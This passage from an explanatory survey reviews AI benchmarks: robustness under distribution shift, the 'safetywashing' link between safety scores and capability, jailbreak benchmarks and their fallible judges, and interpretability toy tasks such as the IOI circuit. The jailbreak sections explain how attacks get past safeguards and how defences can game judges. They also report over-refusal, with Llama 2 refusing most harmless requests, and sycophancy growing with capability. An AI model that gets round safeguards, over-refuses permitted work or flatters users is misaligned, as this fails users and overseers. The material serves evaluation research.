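where Φ⁻¹ is the rescaling, and *a* and *b* depend on the two datasets. For the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues built, the line explained 99.6% of the variation between models. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. Changing the network's design, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it.

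Miller and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model. If high-dimensional data shift in a random direction, the direction is almost certainly unrelated to whatever a particular classifier relies on, so the shift harms every classifier in the same way. If an attacker instead chooses the direction to exploit a particular classifier, the linear trend no longer holds. This fits the evidence that ordinary networks have almost no robustness to norm-bounded perturbations, however accurate they are.

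The line gives researchers a stricter test of a robustness method. Suppose it predicts 68% accuracy under shift for a model with 85% ordinary accuracy, and 75% for one with 90%. A new method raises a model's ordinary accuracy from 85% to 90% and its accuracy under shift from 68% to 76%. Any technique that raised ordinary accuracy to 90% would probably have produced seven of those eight points. Miller and colleagues ask anyone who claims robustness as a separate achievement to show a model above the line.

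Some shifts don't produce a linear relationship between accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the shifted data. On the tumour task, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even make the more accurate models do worse under shift. A developer therefore can't assume that a model with higher accuracy at the training hospitals will be safer in a new one.

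### How *Safetywashing* separates safety from capability

Ren's co-authors include Dan Hendrycks, who co-created ImageNet-C and had argued that safety research shouldn't also make models more capable. Ren's team wanted to know which safety benchmarks a developer could improve on just by training a more capable model.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had the same mean and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum that varies most between models, which they used as each model's capabilities score. This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results, so models that did well on one of these benchmarks tended to do well on the others.

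Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. For *n* models without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%. For comparison, two capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

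| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
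| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

QuALITY is on the list because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Image classifiers were also tested on some benchmarks that track general capability and some that don't. Scores on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that classifiers find hard, had a correlation of 97.9% with ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Resistance to small adversarial perturbations had a correlation of −41.8% with it.

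The choice of metric can matter as much as the topic. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. The Brier score, a common measure where lower is better, adds a term for uncertainty to the calibration error, so the first model scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

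Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains. One of their examples involves BBQ, a test of social bias. BBQ tests for bias with ambiguous questions and includes, for comparison, questions whose answers are clear from the context. Google DeepMind reported scores on the clear questions as a safety metric, although those scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

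### Objections to the method

A score can follow general capability and still matter for safety. If a more capable model helps a self-driving car misread fewer signs in fog, its passengers are safer. Miller and colleagues accept raising ordinary accuracy as a valid way to improve robustness. Ren and colleagues don't deny that such properties are desirable, but they argue that safety researchers add little by working on them, and that more capable models also bring new dangers, so overall risk may not fall.

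A high correlation also doesn't prove that capability caused the safety score. Companies with the most capable models may spend the most on safety training, so the correlation could partly reflect successful safety work. And a comparison between models is weak evidence about a method tested on one fixed model, where capability may hardly change. The Brier score, for example, can be a fair way to compare calibration methods on a single model. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular. They cite research on image corruptions, which moved away from measures that control for accuracy, such as the relative score Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed.

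The estimates also depend on which models are tested. With 26 independent models and no true relationship, chance alone would often produce correlations of up to about 0.4 in either direction. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how unstable small samples can be, using R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. The share of harmless records that models correctly identified had a correlation of 0.85 with general knowledge across the first nine models, but only 0.16 across twenty. A different metric on the same benchmark, which also counts the unsafe records, gave a correlation of 0.71.

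A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. Random scores would also have a low correlation. On R-Judge's official metric, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a comparison of 56 benchmarks, finds that capability benchmarks rank models consistently, while safety benchmarks that share a label such as "bias" or "refusal" often disagree. They may disagree because safety has many dimensions, rather than because the tests are badly made.

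A safety score can have a strong negative correlation with capability because more capable models can help people do more harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) notes that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with weapon design and GPT-2 can't. WMDP measures this kind of knowledge and reverses the score, so scores fall as capability rises, and the correlation is about as strong as QuALITY's. Developers therefore can't use WMDP to pass off a more capable model as safer, but the benchmark still measures a kind of capability.

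### Counting only the extra progress

When scores on a benchmark rise with general capability, a researcher can report safety progress that a better model would have brought anyway. Suppose today's best model scores 60 and a new safety method raises its score to 70. A year later, a more capable model scores 75 without the method and 77 with it. The reported gain was ten points, but the lasting gain is two, apart from any benefit the method had during that year. A researcher who chose the problem because they expected a quick improvement on the benchmark therefore has reason to reconsider.

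That year may still matter if people are relying on the weaker model in a hospital. Otherwise, Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to work on problems that will remain or get worse as models improve. Sycophancy was one such problem in their data, where more capable models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them.

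## Robustness benchmarks for language models

More capable models don't necessarily resist jailbreaks better. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that general capability explained only about 10% of the differences between models in jailbreak resistance. To measure this resistance, researchers borrowed the format of image benchmarks. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) built the *JailbreakBench* leaderboard from RobustBench's code, and five of them had also worked on RobustBench. But harmfulness is harder to check than an image's label, because people often disagree about whether a piece of text is harmful.

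### What the benchmarks supply

A jailbreak benchmark usually has a list of harmful requests, a judge and a score. An attack alters each request to get past the model's safeguards, the model replies, and the judge (often another language model) decides whether the attack worked. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attack worked.

The list can mislead if its requests are repetitive or harmless. AdvBench, an early list from 2023, has 520 requests written by a language model. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that 24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions, so a model that learned to refuse this one request could improve its score by almost five percentage points. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) sampled 20 AdvBench requests at random and found that a web search could answer half of them, so a model that answers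 those requests gives an attacker little extra help.

HarmBench has 510 requests, including some that refer to a specific document or picture, which makes them much harder to answer by searching. JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, to catch models that refuse too much. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, resisted many attacks but also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, even without any added defence.

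Researchers were already studying jailbreaks before these benchmarks existed. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different ways of testing automated attacks in earlier papers, and built HarmBench partly because nobody could compare the results. There is better evidence that availability affects which benchmark researchers use. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, examined 31 benchmarks for jailbreaks and two other safety problems. Papers with working public code gained citations faster than papers without public code, but measures of code quality had no clear relationship to citations. Citations also rose with the prominence of a benchmark's best-known author. These are correlations, and they concern the choice between benchmarks more than the choice of problem.

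Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without changes. Two groups that report results on the same benchmark may therefore have repaired it in different ways.

### How a judge can mislead

The first judges used string matching, which looks for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every reply without one as a successful attack. Chao and colleagues compared this method with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 replies. String matching agreed with the experts only 56.0% of the time and counted 64.2% of the harmless replies as harmful. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the replies alone could change an attack's score by up to 30%.

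String matching can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Souly and colleagues paid people to rate replies to 17 kinds of jailbreak, and the ranking from string matching had a correlation of −0.39 with the ranking from these ratings. Part of the reason is that jailbreaks often make a model less competent, so it stops refusing but produces nonsense. Souly and colleagues therefore proposed a judge that also rates how specific and convincing a reply is, with each rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

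score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 0.75 for being specific and 0.25 for being convincing scores 0.5. A reply that complies but has no useful content scores 0, like a refusal.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three models with 50 AdvBench requests. They scored the replies by string matching, with a trained classifier, and with a language model that followed Souly and colleagues' instructions. The averages for three of the attacks, with letters in place of their names, show how much depends on the judge:

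| Attack | String matching | Trained classifier | Souly and colleagues' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| B | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| C | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Attack A ranked first of the eight under string matching and last under Souly and colleagues' criteria, where it did worse than no attack. Nguyen and colleagues read one model's 50 final replies to attack A and found that 31 only repeated the request in English. The classifier scored A much higher than the language model did and B much lower, so the two graders differed in more than overall strictness.

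An attack's success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%. On one model, an attack allowed up to 25 replies per request led an attack allowed only one by 32 percentage points. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both at most five replies and simplified the first attack's search, the first attack trailed by 50 points.

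Some disagreement between judges comes from different definitions of success. If a model agrees to write malicious software but the code doesn't work, HarmBench counts the attack as a success, because Mazeika and colleagues want to know whether the safeguards failed. Souly and colleagues would give the reply a low score because it doesn't help the attacker much. Both definitions are reasonable, but under the second a model can look safer just because it is less competent.

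In the HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT papers, the judge that each team had built or chosen did best on data that the team had put together. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six judges on the same two sets of human-labelled replies. HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's judges did well, but JailbreakBench's did noticeably worse. On the set without outright refusals, 35% of the replies it counted as successful jailbreaks had been labelled failures by humans. However, Mu gave JailbreakBench's instructions to a different language model, so he did not test the original judge.

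A defence can also score well because it resembles the judge. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful replies and the judge flags 80 of them. A defence that filters replies with a copy of the judge blocks exactly those 80. The judge then flags none of the other 20, so the measured attack success rate is 0%. A different filter might also block 80 replies, but with errors independent of the judge's. The judge would flag about 16 of the 20 that got through, so this filter would look worse although it blocked just as many. To prevent this, Chao and colleagues don't allow submissions to use JailbreakBench's own judge, although a defence that uses another model with similar errors could still benefit.

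### Why jailbreaks are harder to study than altered images

Rando and colleagues argue in a position paper that security problems for language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the problem of adversarial perturbations to images was. Their first case study is jailbreaks.

In the image task, the limit on how much an attacker can change the image is meant to keep the right answer the same, and it gives every defender the same set of attacks to resist. Jailbreaks have no comparable limit. A chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the user types, so any text could be an attack. Some successful attacks are clearly trivial, as when a user supplies harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, but researchers have no agreed rule for excluding them.

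Attacks are also harder to find. Text can't change by tiny amounts as pixel values can, and nobody has a formula for harm, so an automated attack has to optimize a rough substitute. Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks than programs do. This also hinders defenders, because adversarial training needs a program that can find the worst cases. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against one automated attack and reduced that attack's success rate to 5.9%, but the training helped less against attacks that worked differently.

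Errors by the judges make evaluations less reliable, and attackers may be able to fool the judges too. It is hard to measure how much a defence reduces a chatbot's usefulness, because people use chatbots for many tasks. Companies update their models without announcing it, so researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system. Defences with good benchmark scores have often failed against attackers who adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin, 2025) found this for all 12 defences it examined.

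### The case for smaller, better-defined problems

Rando and colleagues accept two reasons for studying attacks, exposing a real weakness and advancing scientific understanding, and want each paper to state which one it has. A paper that aims to expose a real weakness can use a loosely defined problem as long as the potential harm is clear. For scientific understanding, they recommend more work on toy problems, with formal, well-defined sub-problems that allow researchers to compare methods and build on earlier results.

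One possible robustness sub-problem would limit an attacker to adding a fixed amount of text before a request. A precise definition has made progress possible in unlearning, which means removing data or knowledge from a trained model. Researchers have exact solutions for making a model behave as if it had never seen a particular training example, but they have no comparable solution, or even a clear test, for removing all dangerous knowledge about biological weapons.

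Rando and colleagues acknowledge that a precise definition wasn't enough to solve the image robustness problem, but argue that researchers who can't solve a precise problem have little hope of solving a vague one. The precise definition at least made the failure visible. A low attack success rate on a jailbreak benchmark might mean that the defence works, that the attack was weak or that the judge missed successful attacks.

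A restricted text problem might also be more realistic than the image problem, because anyone with access to a chatbot can type anything into it. A model that fails against attackers who can add only 20 words will also fail against ordinary users with the same access, so a poor score would be a good reason not to rely on its safeguards.

Rando and colleagues also discuss the view that the field has at last turned to real security, because researchers could have limited how attackers change text, as they had with pixels, but mostly chose to face attackers without limits. This is a good defence of the researchers' choice of problem, but it doesn't make their scores easier to interpret. Others think that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image errors, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, not judge when they would be correct. Rando and colleagues answer that the same dangerous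 knowledge can take many forms, which makes it hard to check that a model will never reveal it.

Companies increasingly combine several safeguards and keep some details secret. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users but worry that outsiders can't properly test such systems.

Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although every model tested could still be broken. Rando and colleagues distinguish this kind of improvement from worst-case security, which they think has barely improved. The extra hours probably deter many casual users, but a determined group could easily spend a day on an attack.

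### Where the benchmarks stand in 2026

AIMS, a Stanford database of benchmark results, marks both HarmBench and JailbreakBench as saturated, which usually means that a test has little room left to separate the best models. The AIMS entry for HarmBench covers 81 models, but they received the harmful requests directly, without any attack, so the results are weak evidence of how well those models resist jailbreaks. The entry for JailbreakBench does include attacks, but only from five methods that researchers had already released.

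Newer benchmarks keep more of their material secret. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) withholds the altered requests, because developers could train on them, and the details of the judge, because developers could tune their models to it. This restores the hidden test set of the common task framework, but only authorised reviewers can check the full evidence.

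Maple and colleagues tested eight models with and without attacks. Unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. Three of the models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack. They may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak or failed to understand the altered requests, or the judge may have made mistakes. The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version of the benchmark, but Maple and colleagues warn against treating the smaller gap as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed.

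Maple and colleagues don't publish each model's results for separate types of harm because the judge's error rate is still above their target and the human labels behind it are limited. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 replies and mostly agreed on which were unsafe, but a single reviewer labelled the other 819.

Another approach is to measure the effort an attack takes. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A developer could compare that cost with what likely attackers can afford, which is harder to do with a success rate on a fixed list. But a more skilled attacker might succeed for less, so the measured cost is only an upper limit.

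## Toy tasks for finding circuits in language models

Rando and colleagues wanted jailbreak researchers to work more on small, well-defined problems. Interpretability researchers already do this with toy tasks, which are small, artificial, and easy to define, run and score. In the best-known toy task, a language model must finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Researchers have used it to develop methods for finding circuits, and have learned from it how easily a circuit's score can mislead them.

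### Why Redwood Research chose the task

Wang, Variengien and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the task in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They wanted to explain from start to finish how GPT-2 small, a language model with about 117 million weights, does something it learned from ordinary text. Earlier work had mostly either explained simple behaviour in small models or described complicated behaviour in larger ones only roughly.

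Wang and colleagues picked indirect object identification (IOI) because it is linguistically meaningful and a short procedure solves it: find the two names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the other. The task is also easy to run and score. They generated sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and their main measure was the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the other name's. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. On a single sentence, that difference makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other.

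Redwood then asked the public for more tasks. *Help out Redwood Research's interpretability team by finding heuristics implemented by GPT-2* requested behaviours that occur in training text, follow a simple rule and are within GPT-2 small's abilities, such as forming an acronym. None of these criteria concerned safety. The IOI researchers have also acknowledged that they look for tasks they expect to succeed at, and that IOI is probably easier than most. No leaderboard for circuits existed yet, so tractability drove the original choice rather than a benchmark.

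### The search for the circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones. To find the heads that mattered, Wang and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input. The other input was the same sentence with three unrelated names ("When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave an apple to"), which has no single right answer. If patching a head lowers the logit difference, that head probably carried information needed for the task.

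A head can affect the output directly or through other heads. Wang and colleagues developed a version called path patching, which changes only the direct route from a head to a chosen destination. They started at the output and worked backwards:

1. Three heads in the late layers directly raise the logit difference. They attend mostly to the right name and copy whichever name they attend to, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Two other heads do the opposite and lower the score of the name they attend to.
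2. Four earlier heads steer the name movers. When Wang and colleagues patched all four, the name movers attended more to the repeated name, so these heads normally direct attention away from it.
3. Those four heads rely on still earlier ones, which detect that a name has appeared before and pass on its position.
4. As a check, Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the job. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

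The circuit has 26 attention heads in seven groups. Each head matters only at certain words, so the circuit covers 1.1% of the combinations of head and word position. The account is incomplete because Wang and colleagues studied only attention heads. They left the MLP layers, the model's other main components, in place, and the model can't do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are removed.

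### How faithfulness works

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit by mean ablation, replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. This removes the information about which name is right but keeps, for example, the fact that a name should come next. With those heads ablated, the logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.

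Mueller and colleagues use a later definition of faithfulness, which also takes account of what the model does with nothing left in it:

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(N) − m(empty)),

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model, C is the circuit and "empty" is the model with every component removed. If m(N) = 4, m(empty) = 0.5 and m(C) = 3.3, then

f = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8.

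A circuit that does no better than the empty model scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. Dividing 3.3 by 4 would give 0.825, because it would include the 0.5 that the empty model also gets.

A high score doesn't show that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the two heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. They therefore added a harder test, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed heads at random. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference.

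### How the task spread

Researchers soon studied other toy tasks in much the same way:

| Task | Example | Right answer | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Mary | GPT-2 small |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" | Any two digits above 17 | GPT-2 small |
| Docstring | Notes on a Python function that have covered its inputs "state" and "size" | The next input, "shape" | A four-layer language model |
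| Modular addition | 9 + 5 on a 12-hour clock | 2 | A small network trained only on such sums |

Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied the greater-than task in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), and Variengien had also worked on IOI. The network that performed modular addition used a method based on Fourier analysis, which represents numbers as waves. Sharkey and colleagues note that people understood this strategy only in retrospect.

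*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) then turned several of these case studies into a test for automatic methods. The paper's program, ACDC, starts at the output and works backwards through the connections between components. It patches each connection and deletes it if the model's predictions change by less than a set threshold. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

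Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC and two rival methods mainly by how well the methods recovered circuits that people had already found. They called their metrics imperfect, but this scoring made earlier findings the ground truth for later methods. One of those findings, the IOI circuit, had failed the hardest completeness test in the paper that introduced it.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the IOI circuit the most studied in any language model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, call IOI the most widely used task for finding circuits. Both claims are informed judgements rather than counts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) provides some direct evidence of why people keep choosing IOI, giving four reasons for using it again: the model gets some sentences right and others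 wrong, the answer is a single word, the templates are easy to vary, and there are earlier findings to compare with. The first three reasons were true of the task from the start, while the fourth depends on earlier research and grows stronger with every new paper.

Earlier work also affects the choice of model. Chen and colleagues report their main results on GPT-2 because it is the only model that all the earlier methods support.

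The IOI task is now so well known that it has become a poor test for AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent asked to discover the circuit might recall it instead. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, including its main types of attention head, and refers to published work on it.

### How the kind of ablation changes the score

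Miller and colleagues retested the IOI circuit, varying how they removed the rest of the model. The original method had given a score of 87%, but other reasonable methods gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

Removing only the connections between components gave much higher scores than removing whole components. Replacing a value with its value on one other sentence tended to give lower scores than replacing it with an average. Scores were also lower when values were replaced at every word rather than only where, according to the circuit's description, a head didn't matter. The combination that best matched Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit had a median score well over 100%. A score that high means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does.

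A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 1 and 5, and the circuit's are 2 and 3. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5/3, or 83%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 200% and 60%, which average 130%. Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by computing the percentages first.

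The scores also varied widely between sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit can therefore average 87% and still behave quite unlike the model on many sentences. The model's own average also hides failures. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* (2024) reports that GPT-2 small, when run on all 9 million sentences that fit one set of the original templates, failed for a noticeable share of names, including Lisa.

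Methods disagree partly because they test different things. Setting a component's output to zero can destroy the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to include the parts that produce it. Mean ablation leaves that information in place, so the circuit needs only the parts that choose between names. Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation is part of what defines the task. In small models built with a known circuit, they also found that the correct circuit depended on the kind of ablation.

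They also compared the methods of seven earlier papers and found that no two were the same. A leaderboard can remove this variation by fixing the ablation, as Mueller and colleagues' does, but this can't show that the chosen ablation is the right one.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A task can have more than one right answer even when the score is fixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple logical functions so that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations.

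Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that could do indirect object identification (IOI) with all the others set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and with either one alone, the model scored the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. The sets shared only 96 connections, while two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

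The penalty wasn't the main cause. In 20 searches without it, each from a different random start, only 20 connections appeared in every result. On the docstring task, two circuits with accuracies of 98.9% and 100% overlapped by 11%.

Chen and colleagues also found a circuit of only three connections that got 86.7% of IOI sentences right. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer and a single attention head to the output. Judging by its number, the head is one of two that Wang and colleagues found to lower the right name's score. It may still produce the right answer by lowering the repeated name's score even more. Someone who found only this circuit would give a very different account of how GPT-2 does the task.

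Part of the variety probably arises because the test is lenient: a circuit counts as accurate if it scores the right name above the other name, regardless of how it scores the rest of the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues tried another search method with a stricter goal, matching the model's predictions for every possible next word. The least similar pair of circuits then overlapped by 34%, compared with 6.4% when only the two names counted. A stricter score narrows the choice of circuits, but they can still differ substantially.

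*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on one variant of a task can have low faithfulness on another. The model may handle different sentences in different ways, in which case it is a mistake to look for a single IOI circuit.

Chen and colleagues still think searching for circuits is worthwhile, because the circuits have real effects on the model's behaviour, but they regard each one as only one of many possible mechanisms. A developer who disabled a circuit for a dangerous behaviour therefore couldn't assume that the behaviour was gone. Similarly, removing the name movers barely affected GPT-2's performance on IOI.

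### The dispute over toy tasks

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Stephen Casper complains that much of the field's progress comes from cherry-picked models and tasks, and he worries that methods developed this way won't keep up with real AI systems. If researchers pick a task because they expect their method to work on it, success is weak evidence that the method will work on other tasks. For example, a method that can explain only 5% of behaviours has a 64% chance of explaining at least one of 20 chosen at random, and a paper about that one would look like a success.

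Casper therefore set two puzzles so that solvers couldn't choose their own tasks. Each was a small network trained on labels from a secret rule, which solvers had to recover. Stefan Heimersheim, who had helped find the docstring circuit, solved both with Marius Hobbhahn. Casper considered their thorough explanation of the first network, which classified handwritten digits, a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. They also explained how the second network classified pairs of numbers, but argued that nobody could feasibly recover the rule from it. The network seemed to label each pair by its similarity to nearby examples instead of following a simple procedure. If larger networks often work like this, tasks with short solutions, such as IOI, mislead researchers about how much they can expect to explain.

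One Redwood researcher, after skimming at least 10,000 passages of web text, considered the exact IOI task rather marginal even to what GPT-2 does. In its call for tasks, Redwood had described IOI as abundant in training text. Both could be right, since a pattern can occur many thousands of times in a huge collection of text and still be a tiny share of it. Redwood also acknowledged in the call that such sentences are hard to pick out automatically, so neither side had a count.

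Wang and colleagues defend narrow cases by comparing them to biology, where studying one species has led to discoveries about others. Goodfellow made much the same comparison for small perturbations. The backup heads may be an example, because they showed that removing a component can make others take over its work. A reader who replied to Casper argued more practically that toy problems need few resources and are open to almost anyone, so researchers can quickly find out which new methods deserve a larger test and drop the rest.

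This second argument is strong if failure on a toy task predicts failure on harder ones, as Carlini and colleagues argued about small image perturbations. The shared task has also exposed weaknesses in the field's measurements, since Miller and colleagues and Chen and colleagues could compare their results with a circuit that everyone knew. But passing a toy task is weaker evidence of success on harder ones, and Mueller and colleagues warn that reusing the same tasks can lead to hill climbing on narrow sets of examples.

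A toy task with the wrong ground truth can also rule out good methods. Suppose a benchmark treated the first of Chen and colleagues' two IOI circuits as the right answer. A method that found the second would recover only 96 of 1,158 connections, or about 8%, even though both circuits do the task perfectly.

Casper wants more benchmarks, provided that they go beyond toy problems and researchers don't overfit to them. One kind he proposes would test whether an interpretability tool helps people predict how a model will handle new inputs, which doesn't require deciding which circuit is the true one. Wang and colleagues did a small test of this kind. Their circuit depends on detecting the repeated name, so they expected the model to make more errors if an extra sentence repeated the other name as well. Its error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%, but was only 0.4% when the extra sentence used the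 already repeated name. They conceded that people could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort.

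## Compiled models with a known right answer

Nobody can be fully sure of the correct circuit in a network trained in the ordinary way. If ACDC, Conmy and colleagues' automatic circuit finder, reported a connection that was missing from the circuit people had found, nobody could tell which result was wrong. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing the circuit first, then either compiling a program into weights or training a network to do a chosen computation in chosen components. Both approaches provide a known circuit to score against, but the resulting networks differ from the ones people want to understand.

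### From a program to weights

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match the parts of a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-2 and other language models. An elementwise operation changes each item in a sequence separately, as an MLP layer does. A select operation marks which positions to read from for each position in the sequence, and an aggregate operation averages the values at those positions. Together, these two operations correspond to an attention head.

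Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Their main example calculates, at each position, what fraction of the letters so far are an x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the input "xacx", the program gives these values:

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
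| Is this letter an x? (is_x) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions to average over (prevs) | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Fraction so far (frac_prevs) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles the program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program, with one node for each operation.
2. It lists the values that each variable could take, which is possible because the set of letters and the length of the input are limited.
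3. It turns each elementwise operation into an MLP and each select-aggregate pair into an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts.
4. It assigns these parts to layers, so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. It gives every variable its own place in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that all the layers read from and write to.
6. It writes out the weights.

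The compiled network has 14 numbers at each position, and 12 of them encode the input. The first attention layer and the final MLP layer do nothing. The first MLP layer writes a 1 in the thirteenth place wherever the letter is an x. An attention head then attends equally to all positions up to the current one, averages those 1s and 0s, and writes the result in the fourteenth place. The correct circuit is therefore that MLP and that attention head, so a method that reports any other circuit is wrong.

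### How compiled weights differ from learned ones

Most of the weights and internal values in a compiled network are zero. Each variable keeps its own place in the residual stream in every layer, even those that don't use it. But trained networks seem to pack many features into fewer dimensions, so the features overlap. An interpretability tool could do well on a compiled network just because the variables are separated.

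Tracr can't reproduce some of what language models do. RASP programs produce a definite output, while many components in a language model only make some next words more or less likely. Lindner and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever compile a full language model, and Weiss and colleagues point out that nobody could write one in any programming language.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions, leaving the other weights fixed. The counting network worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. It kept the variables needed for the task, mostly in separate dimensions, and dropped the inputs for letters other than x.

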